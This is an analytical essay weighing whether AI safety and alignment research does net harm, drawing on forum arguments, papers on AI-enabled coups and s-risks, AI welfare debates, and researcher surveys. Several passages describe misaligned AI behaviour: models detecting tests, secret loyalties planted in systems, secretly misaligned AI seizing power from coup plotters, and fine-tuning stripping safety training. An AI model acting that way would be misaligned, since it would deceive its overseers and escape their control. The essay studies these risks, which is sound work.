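Suppose safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe after release from 50% to 20%, but raises the chance of release from 10% to 80%. Total risk then rises from 5% to 16%. If the chance of release had been 60% without the research, total risk would have fallen from 30% to 16%. The success of Barnard's argument therefore depends mainly on whether companies would have withheld the system without the research. A company under heavy pressure from competitors might have released it anyway.

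The effect of safety research also depends on how danger grows as AI becomes more powerful. If it grows gradually, any reduction in failures is useful. The situation is worse if danger appears suddenly, for example once a model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers might then fix all the visible faults in weaker systems, and a company that had already released several profitable products would expect the next one to be safe too.

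Barnard thinks some kinds of safety research are riskier than others. A company that sells language models has its own reasons to stop them from making racist remarks. An outside researcher who does that work for the company adds little safety and leaves it with more money to spend on capabilities. Companies have less reason to pay for theory that would benefit everyone, so an outside theorist is more likely to improve safety. But theory could also do the most damage, if it supplied the missing piece that made an almost-safe AGI profitable.

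He would still continue safety research while its value is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A commenter thought the opposite was often true, since people are reluctant to shut down a field that pays their salaries, and outsiders find it hard to judge whether it should be shut down.

Dan Hendrycks accepts that companies are more likely to release systems that seem safe, but he thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He adds that the same objection would apply to any discussion of AI risk, since it might draw attention and investment to AI, and he doesn't see that as a reason to keep the subject secret. Christiano thinks the commercial effect is larger, because errors and confident falsehoods rule out many uses of AI. He would still do the work because the numbers in his formula are small.

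### Who uses the results

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extends the argument to almost all technical safety work. Companies want AI systems that do what people ask, so when researchers find a better way to achieve this, companies adopt it almost immediately in their products and in the tools their programmers use to build the next model. Critch concludes that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time until AGI.

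Critch gives three examples of how developers can misuse a good result. An obedient model will help a programmer who asks it to write code for an unsafe AGI. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. A truthful model will give true answers to someone with a dangerous project.

Critch does not conclude that researchers should stop, partly because he doubts that shorter timelines are always bad. If AGI arrives late, it may have a lot of spare computing power to exploit, and its abilities could grow more abruptly. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could see what was coming. He thinks the safety of a technical advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He wants researchers to think about this in advance instead of trusting the word "safety", though he has no simple method for doing so.

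An example from Christiano suggests that the effect of safety research depends a lot on who uses it. Well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic trained a very similar chatbot and used it for research with almost no publicity. OpenAI made ChatGPT free for anyone to use, which generated enormous excitement. Christiano thought critics should object to that decision, not to the safety research that had made the product better.

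"Almost always" seems too strong if it covers all of safety research. Critch's mechanism applies to methods that make a model more obedient or easier to debug. It hardly applies to screening orders for synthetic DNA or blocking questions about making pathogens, because neither helps a programmer build a better model.

### Safeguards that only cautious companies adopt

The argument that safety research holds back the wrong companies comes from a post of April 2026. It has four premises:

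1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are likelier to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend than reckless companies will.

Suppose researchers keep showing that AI needs more safeguards. Cautious companies adopt these safeguards and slow down, but reckless companies do not. Investors move their money to the companies that are ahead, and those companies' models also get better at helping to build the next models. Eventually a reckless company has a large lead, which it might not have had if the researchers had found nothing.

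The first premise is plausible, but the argument works only if the lead lasts. The post concedes that the top companies now have similar capabilities, although their attitudes to safety differ. Nielsen observes that tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform a leading system within a few years of its release. Followers can evidently catch up, so the argument relies heavily on AI becoming good enough at improving itself to keep the leader ahead.

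The post calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test may force a company to retrain its model. A cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. The post cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred federal contractors from using its products. But customers also pay for reliability, and safety research can make existing safeguards cheaper as well as add new ones.

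A rough calculation shows how much the delay from safeguards matters. Suppose two companies start with equal capabilities. The reckless one doubles its capabilities every 12 months, while safeguards mean that the cautious one takes 15. After five years the reckless company has doubled five times and the cautious one four, so the reckless company is twice as capable by this measure. If researchers streamline the safeguards so that the cautious company doubles every 12.5 months, the reckless company's lead is only about 15%. Safety research therefore widens the gap if it adds requirements that slow the cautious company, and narrows it if it makes existing requirements quicker to meet.

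Few people would dispute the third premise if a cautious company and a reckless one had equally powerful systems. The reckless company tests less, has weaker protection against misuse, and uses its own models internally without good evidence that they are aligned. The difference between the two would be much smaller if nobody knew how to align such a system, because the cautious company's precautions might fail too.

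The fourth premise depends on whether a safeguard benefits the company that adopts it. Reckless companies have good reason to ignore a safeguard that only costs money, but they too will want one that makes their model more useful. Several commenters on Soares's note disagreed about this. One doubted that alignment could be given to every AI like a vaccine, because other companies and countries had no obligation to use it. Another replied that they would have a strong incentive to use it if an aligned system cost no more to build than an unaligned one and had any commercial benefit.

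Research can also affect whether strong policy work happens at all. Evidence of danger may persuade a government to regulate, and the government can then require safeguards that have been tested. In the post's most hopeful scenario, which would be hard to reach without the research, officials enforce safety standards that researchers helped design, so every company slows down.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the danger from a more reckless leader outweighs the extra safety at every company that did adopt the safeguards. The post does not estimate either. Its advice is milder than its main claim. It recommends more spending on policy and advocacy, ideally without cutting research.

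This argument and Critch's are hard to apply to the same piece of research. An expensive safeguard that does nothing for customers may handicap cautious companies, but it won't speed up deployment. If a method makes models more useful, it will speed up deployment, but reckless companies will adopt it too, so they won't gain an advantage over cautious ones.

### The case for stopping

A short 2024 post on the forum LessWrong went further than any of these arguments and called for safety research to stop, or at least to continue only under guarantees of secrecy. Its author claimed that AI systems were still failing in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing those failures would leave only ones that people could not understand or anticipate. The author also argued that AI companies were getting valuable research for free, and that if it stopped, capabilities would advance somewhat more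 slowly and the public would see the harms while they were still small. The author thought the change was urgent because companies would begin training AI on huge collections of biometric and brain data within five to seven years.

Several readers questioned the claim about failures. Obvious and hidden faults can exist in the same system, so leaving the obvious ones in place does not prevent the hidden ones. The plan works only if visible failures make companies or governments more careful. One reader thought companies with unreliable products might instead try to compensate with more capable ones. Another argued that progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, and that safety research contributed little to either.

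The most concrete reply compared headcounts: more than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally talented, capabilities progress would be less than 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and tried as hard as possible to speed them up. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this made them half as productive, safety progress would fall by 50%. Like Christiano's formula, the comparison fails if safety researchers have unusually important ideas about capabilities.

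People also disagreed about whether safety work on today's models helps make AGI safe. A defender of the research said that people usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first, as engineers learned to control simple machines long before they landed rockets on barges. A critic replied that safety research has to bring a working solution closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer, and that hardly anyone had a specific account of how adjusting and inspecting language models would lead to a safe AGI. Both could be right about different projects, since solving an easier problem may help with the hard one in some cases but not in others.

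A more moderate suggestion was to work only on problems that will appear in systems more powerful than today's. This would help companies less in the short term, because they have no such systems to sell. Another reader asked how anyone could do this when nobody knows what those problems are and studying them probably requires systems more powerful than any that exist. Secrecy could also fail in practice, because researchers can leave a safety organisation and take what they know to a less careful company. Unlike a military project, a private laboratory can't threaten them with decades in prison.

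## Objections that apply even if safety research succeeds

Some objections to safety research apply even if it does not speed up the development of powerful AI, because they concern what happens when the research succeeds or nearly succeeds. An AI that obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to be a dictator. An AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one that is indifferent to people. And if AI systems have interests of their own, the methods used to control them may wrong them.

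### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity would be dangerous whether or not it was aligned. A misaligned AGI may take over, because power and resources help with almost any goal, and the people who control an aligned one can use it to dominate everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the second danger depends on whose goals the AGI shares, and doesn't follow from the definition of alignment alone. If the AGI shares only the goals of a company's owners, they can use it against anyone else. There would be no one left to use it against if it shared the goals of every being whose interests matter morally. But the group whose goals it shares can change, because the techniques that align a model with one set of goals also work for others, and a tiny amount of further training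 can undo a company's safety training.

How long the AGI stays aligned also matters. Under "static" alignment, its goals match its owner's today but may not change when the owner's do, while under "dynamic" alignment they keep matching the owner's goals as those change. A coup takes many steps, so a plotter would much prefer a dynamically aligned system, which accepts each new order.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several influential techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. RLHF makes models more helpful and honest, including towards someone who wants dangerous information. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but a model without the helpfulness training would arguably have been much less dangerous. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. It can make a model less honest as easily as more honest,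 though for now only the model's designers can do this, unless they publish the model or somebody steals it. Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction from people, so whoever gains control of the system can give it new goals.

Robustness research seems much safer in this respect. It makes a model's behaviour more stable and so harder for an attacker to redirect, although a perfectly robust system with bad goals would also be hard to fix. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are also hopeful about AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if it is working against its developers. Many policy measures, such as independent testing before release and clear liability for harm, reduce both dangers. The open release of powerful models is harder to judge, because it spreads power more widely but also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

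Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want researchers to give up on alignment, since it may still prevent more harm than it enables. A simple formula shows what this depends on:

Risk of takeover = (1 − a) × m + a × u

Here a is the probability that AGI is aligned, m is the probability that a misaligned AGI takes over, and u is the probability that people use an aligned AGI to take over. Improving alignment lowers the total risk of takeover whenever m is larger than u. If m is 50% and u is 10%, raising a from 40% to 60% cuts the risk from 34% to 26%. But the two kinds of takeover may not be equally bad. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, suggests that a human ruler might be more likely to inflict suffering deliberately. With these numbers, better alignment does net harm if takeover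 by people is more than five times as bad as takeover by AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe more concretely how people might seize power. A coup has usually needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people trust.
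- A few people gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons development or hacking.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Better alignment techniques would help with the first route and perhaps the second. Exclusive access depends more on who owns the systems and who may use them.

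Some of the remedies for the danger of a coup are safety research. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. So the danger of a coup counts against some alignment work, but it is also a reason to fund auditing and security.

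Karnofsky thinks protection against sabotage is useful even if only some companies have it. If three companies out of ten can prevent anyone from planting a secret loyalty in their models, the world has three AI systems it can trust, whereas if only three can prevent theft, a thief will steal from one of the other seven. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that such protection could backfire, because countries that fear sabotage may be less eager to race for superintelligence. Karnofsky replied that they might race anyway, for fear that their rivals would.

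A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that takeover by people could lead to takeover by AI, though the formula above treats them as separate dangers. People who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power for them, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI is secretly misaligned, they have given it an excellent opportunity to take over. Preventing coups would therefore reduce both risks.

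### Almost the right values

People who prioritize preventing extreme suffering have a different concern about alignment. They worry about suffering risks, or s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". An AI with a slightly wrong version of human values might create a great many minds that can suffer, whereas one whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone but would have no particular reason to create such minds.

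Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this a "near miss" and gives two simplified examples. In the first, programmers give an AGI a perfect description of what people value and tell it to produce as much of that as possible. A mistake puts a minus sign in front of the description, so the AGI produces as little as possible instead, and a more accurate description makes the result worse. In the second, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illnesses. Tomasik thinks the suffering would be much less intense in this case, because the AGI isn't aiming for it.

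Sign errors do happen. DiGiovanni mentions that OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead. The stakes were low in that case. Developers of a more powerful system could guard against the error with repeated checks and descriptions written by independent teams.

Tomasik's argument may hold even if the chance of error is very small. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AGI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas one whose goal is reversed by mistake would create the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, trying to build an AGI that opposes suffering does harm in expectation. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and it counts only suffering. For someone who values happiness as much as they dislike suffering,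 a successful AGI could do about as much good as a reversed one could do harm, so a one-in-a-million chance of reversal would hardly matter.

The same reasoning applies to alignment research as a whole. If nobody did any, AGI would have nothing like human values, and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. Perfect research would also eliminate the risk. In between, more research raises the risk up to a peak and then lowers it. Nobody knows where the peak is. Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AGI with nearly human values might at least avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser might run simulations of creatures in agony if it found them useful.

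DiGiovanni argues that alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from starting wars or running huge numbers of painful computations, but could also give a sadistic ruler control of a powerful technology. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, and prefers research on how AI systems with different goals can avoid conflict.

One answer is that most safety research does not try to give AI a complete set of human values. A system that summarises reports, asks before acting and stops when told to has no plan for the universe that a sign error could reverse. Safety researchers can also study near misses, as Tomasik recommends, and could conclude that nobody should build an AGI with a complete set of human values. This answer works well for research on monitoring, limited tasks and robustness, but it is weaker for research on how machines could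 learn what people value, because someone may later use the results in the project that Tomasik fears.

Avoiding near misses in this way makes the misuse problem harder. An AI that just follows instructions has no complete set of values to get wrong, but it is more useful to a dictator. An AI with firm values of its own might refuse to help the dictator, but its developers would have to instill those values correctly, and they might choose the wrong ones to begin with. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) points out that an AI aligned with society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent, including its neglect of suffering.

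### The interests of AI systems

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider whether safety research could wrong AI systems. Researchers confine AI systems, monitor them, deceive them in tests and alter their goals. Anyone who did this to a person would need a very good justification. Long, Sebo and Sims think the tension is real, and they want researchers to look for measures that are good for both people and AI systems. MINT's review *AI Welfare* calls this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature.

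*AI Welfare Risks* identifies reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour as practices that could harm AI systems. If a system has desires, for example, a restriction may frustrate them. Developers could avoid these harms by not creating systems that merit moral consideration, but *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) warns that this may be unrealistic and that the opportunity to do so may not last.

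All this matters only if AI systems can have interests, which nobody knows how to establish. MINT's review cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the probability that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% for 2050. Even a much lower probability would justify some caution, since companies can run very many copies of the same model.

*Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on the same question, rejects the choice between protecting people and protecting AI. It accepts that the two goals can conflict, but holds that many of the best interventions would serve both. Interpretability is a plausible example, because a researcher who can tell what a model wants can more easily find out whether it is plotting something and whether those wants are being frustrated. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation would reduce safety very little.

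Weaker safety measures might not benefit AI systems. In an interview quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubts that AI takeover and mistreatment of AI are mirror images. The post takes him to mean that a takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. DiGiovanni's fear that an uncontrolled AI might run painful computations is a related concern, since an AI that seizes power need not care about other AI systems.

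The objection is strongest against AI control, which may mean restraining a system that wants something else. Yet control is one of the methods that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend for reducing misuse. A fully aligned system would want to do its work, so restrictions would frustrate it less. But few people would accept breeding humans who wanted only to serve, and aligning a conscious AI might be wrong for a similar reason. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching hospital software and making companies liable for accidents do not raise this problem.

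### Living with uncertainty

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he has to "live with the possibility" that his ultimate impact will be negative. Besides misuse, he worried that a promising alignment method might draw people away from another that would have worked, and that a safety researcher could do harm just by annoying the wrong person. He also considered that AI might have better values than people do, in which case keeping it under human control forever would be a mistake.

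Wiblin was more confident about the next 20 to 50 years. He thought work on interpretability, alignment and security was perhaps 60% likely to help if it had any effect, though most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky found such odds more reasonable for a limited goal, but said most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the future over billions of years.

On that scale, Karnofsky thinks the same uncertainty applies to almost anything. A charity that gives out bed nets can be fairly sure of preventing malaria, but it has no idea how its work will affect every future generation. He does see one difference, which is that nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas for any given AI project, someone else in AI is usually trying to do the opposite. Another difference is that bed nets save lives now, whatever their distant effects.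 Fixing the software in today's hospitals also has an immediate benefit to set against the possible harm, but research on aligning a future AGI may not.

Wiblin also asked whether doubling every kind of safety work could really have only a 51% chance of making things better. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be higher, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out. If 101 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the chance that they do good overall is about 58%. With 10,001 projects, it is about 98%. But real projects are not independent. If they all make AI more obedient, and obedient AI turns out to help dictators more than anyone else, they will all do harm, and adding more of them will not improve the odds. Funders can reduce this danger by also supporting work that would be useful in that case, such as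 audits for secret loyalties.

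## What surveys and joint statements show about agreement

The best evidence that AI researchers want more safety research comes from AI Impacts, a research group. It surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in each of the last three surveys about 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to reply. The researchers offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

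"How much should society prioritize AI safety research," they asked, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized?" The five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more". They defined safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not at improving capabilities. They also told respondents to count only what such research adds "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". Their examples were:

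- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Each respondent received a random subset of the survey's questions, so the 70% comes from 1,329 people, not all 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025, and it also gives the numbers for the earlier surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers responded to that survey, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents.

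| Survey | People who answered the safety question | Wanted "more" or "much more" | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | ±8 points |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | ±6 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | ±2 points |
| December 2024 | at most 1,580 | 72% | at least ±2 points |

The margins of error are at the 95% level, calculated as if respondents were a random sample of researchers. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is much too large to be chance, but the two later increases could be, so support may have stayed level since 2022, including after the release of ChatGPT.

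Baobao Zhang and co-authors had already found strong support in a 2019 survey, but they defined safety differently, so their result is hard to compare with the 49% from 2016. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 researchers invited took part in the 2019 survey.

Journalists have overstated the agreement. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME about the 2023 survey, said that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". However, three in ten respondents did not want AI safety research prioritized more than it already was.

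### What the respondents approved of

The AI Impacts surveys define safety research by its aim, not its effects. A researcher who thinks RLHF did more harm than good by making chatbots profitable could still answer "much more" while thinking of some other kind of safety research. The wording makes this easier because respondents are told not to credit safety research with benefits that come from better capabilities, but aren't asked to consider whether safety research might itself improve capabilities.

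An experiment within the 2023 survey suggests that the details of the definition mattered little to respondents. Half of them saw an additional example of safety research: developing ways to measure and reduce bias in AI models. Researchers have long argued over whether bias belongs under "safety", but the extra example made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.56). Respondents may have already counted work on bias as safety research, or they may have reacted to the phrase "AI safety research" and paid little attention to the list. Either way, the 70% can't be used to work out how many researchers would support interpretability or research on existential risk in particular.

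The words "relative to how much it is currently prioritized" cause a further difficulty, because respondents may have very different ideas of how much safety research already goes on. The answer "more" could come from someone who believes that almost nobody works on safety and wants a few more university posts, or from someone who knows how large the safety teams at AI companies have become and wants them to double in size.

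Other questions in the survey came closer to asking about a particular line of work. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 41% of respondents thought this pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority also considered it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. This doesn't contradict their support for safety research, because here they were asked how alignment compares with other problems in AI, not whether it should get more attention than it does now. The answers show that people can call a problem important and still be unenthusiastic about research on it, perhaps because they think it is too early or too difficult.

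### Faster or slower

The same researchers disagree about whether AI should progress faster. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

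Within the first row, support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

In the 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research and 34% wanted faster AI progress. These add up to 106%, so at least 6% wanted both, provided that the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 24% would have wanted both.

If a safety project also brought more powerful AI closer, some of these researchers would count that as a benefit and others as a cost. Both groups may have told AI Impacts that they wanted more safety research, but they disagree about the side effect that critics of such research worry about most.

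Many researchers are also unsure what to expect from AI, which helps to explain why even those who think disaster unlikely support safety research. In 2023, 68% thought that if AI became better than people at every task, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Portfolio reports that by the end of 2024, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%.

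Opinion may have shifted since then, but the more recent evidence is thin. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping such development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop included in the total. A sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the 40% figure is compatible with no change since 2024.

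### Who answers

AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the researchers it contacted. If the rest care less about safety than those who replied, the 70% is too high. But the gap would have to be large to overturn the majority, because support among everyone contacted falls below half only if fewer than about 46% of the people who did not reply wanted more safety research.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that safety enthusiasts dominated the results. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions irritated them. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower support only from 70% to about 67%. Grace's own checks concern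 the estimates of extinction risk, for which people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

Who was invited may matter more than who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there are especially likely to think that present harms and corporate power matter most, and so to have distinctive objections to what AI companies call safety. Mitchell was invited but ignored the email, as she usually does when strangers ask her for more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior researchers who get less email. The 2024 survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the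 venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group in the summer of 2024, emailing 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints and analysing 4,260 responses. The full results appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed the answers about risk in a later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They think AI Impacts was wrong to treat researchers as forecasters, because asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

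O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started it. AI Impacts gives the rate as 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the UCL team kept. Counting completed surveys gives about 5%, compared with roughly 14% for the AI Impacts survey in 2023. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that people who chose to take part are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

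The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) came up more often. Together, the categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears accounted for at most 12%. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

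O'Donovan and colleagues think the 3% should temper the safety field's interest in speculative, long-term dangers. The figure supports this less than it seems to, because the question asked only for people's greatest worry and so doesn't measure how many also worry about extinction. Portfolio makes a similar point. The two surveys rank the dangers in much the same way. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals.

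The UCL results suggest that many researchers who ask for more safety research probably want better protection against fraud, deepfakes and careless use, rather than a method for aligning superintelligence. Most respondents also agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research, so some who approve of safety research might not want an AI company to choose the projects.

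### A joint statement by two opposing groups

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, names specific kinds of alignment research that all its authors support, though they disagree about almost everything in AI's long-term future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, think AI will probably transform the world within a decade or so. They wrote the article with Narayanan and Kapoor, and with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for breaking the defences of machine-learning systems.

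The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini joined an attempt to identify strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the six together and wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

All six agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems, and that AI will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They support research on aligning both current and future systems, including mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight. They also support research on chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether people can detect bad intentions or mistakes by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The last area they list is the science of generalisation, which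 tries to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training.

This is more support for alignment research than one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essays. The six also agree that alignment should never be the only defence. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, to develop controls that work even if it is, and to keep current systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on their own.

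Two other points of agreement affect the arguments about net harm. The first is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. Anyone who believes this will be less troubled if a safety method makes companies more willing to release a product, at least while the product is not too dangerous. The second is that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic, so companies should quickly disclose the alignment and control techniques they use. That is hard to reconcile with proposals to keep safety research secret.

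The disagreements begin with what the group calls "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. All three expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and they accept that their view of AI would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

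This affects how much the alignment research matters. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider it extremely important because they expect every other method of control to fail against AI that is far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but think other controls can provide much of the protection. Both sides could therefore approve the same interpretability grant, but they might disagree by a factor of ten about how many such grants to make, and the statement does not include a budget.

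Nobody in the group shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment research or represents those who want AI developed as fast as possible. All six members were also willing to spend months looking for common ground. The statement therefore shows that people with two well-developed and very different views can support the same research, but not how many others would.

### What experts rank and what rivals could share

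The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, went into more detail than either AI Impacts or the joint statement. In 2025 it surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and ranked them by how important and tractable the specialists thought they were. Tests for dangerous capabilities and for deception ranked near the top.

The IAPS ranking is more useful to a funder than the AI Impacts figure, because it compares kinds of work. But the specialists had no way to give a project a negative score. Somebody who thought that tests for weapons knowledge would teach attackers what to look for could rate those tests as unimportant or intractable, but not as harmful. The sample was also small for so many topics, and people who specialise in AI security are unlikely to think that research on it is a mistake. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026),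 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted a much larger panel of 272 experts, but about which risks should have priority, not which research, and an expert can rank a risk first and still think that the current research on it is useless.

The Singapore Consensus is a shared agenda that researchers from many countries revise until they can accept it. The first version, from an April 2025 conference in Singapore, divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. Casper and Mindermann explain that the organisers drew proposals for the 2026 edition from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent the draft to all participants and a 14-person steering committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and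 revised it over several rounds.

It is impressive that researchers from rival countries and competing companies agreed on such a long document. But this method is better at finding topics nobody strongly objects to than at choosing between them, so a government that adopted the whole agenda would still have to decide what to fund first. People who want safety research to stop also rarely attend conferences about its priorities.

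Agreeing on a topic is also easier than working on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, considers the risks that joint research between countries such as the United States and China could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. The paper concludes that the most suitable areas for cooperation may include verification methods, which let one country check what another is doing with AI, and shared protocols for handling AI safely.

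Bucknall and co-authors start by asking about side effects, which none of the surveys do, and this changes which projects look attractive. Two governments might both regard tests for weapons knowledge as urgent, as the IAPS specialists did, but a good test contains a detailed account of what an attacker needs to know, so each government might prefer to develop its own. A method for confirming that a data centre is not training a forbidden model reveals much less, and it is more useful if both governments help design it, because then both can trust it.

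### The question that surveys leave out

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether safety research, or any particular kind of it, does more harm than good. The closest evidence is from the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which at most 28% did not want more safety research, including everyone who thought the current level about right. So probably only a minority of researchers think that safety research as a whole does net harm. Even this is uncertain, because someone who thinks the field has done harm so far might want more research of a better kind.

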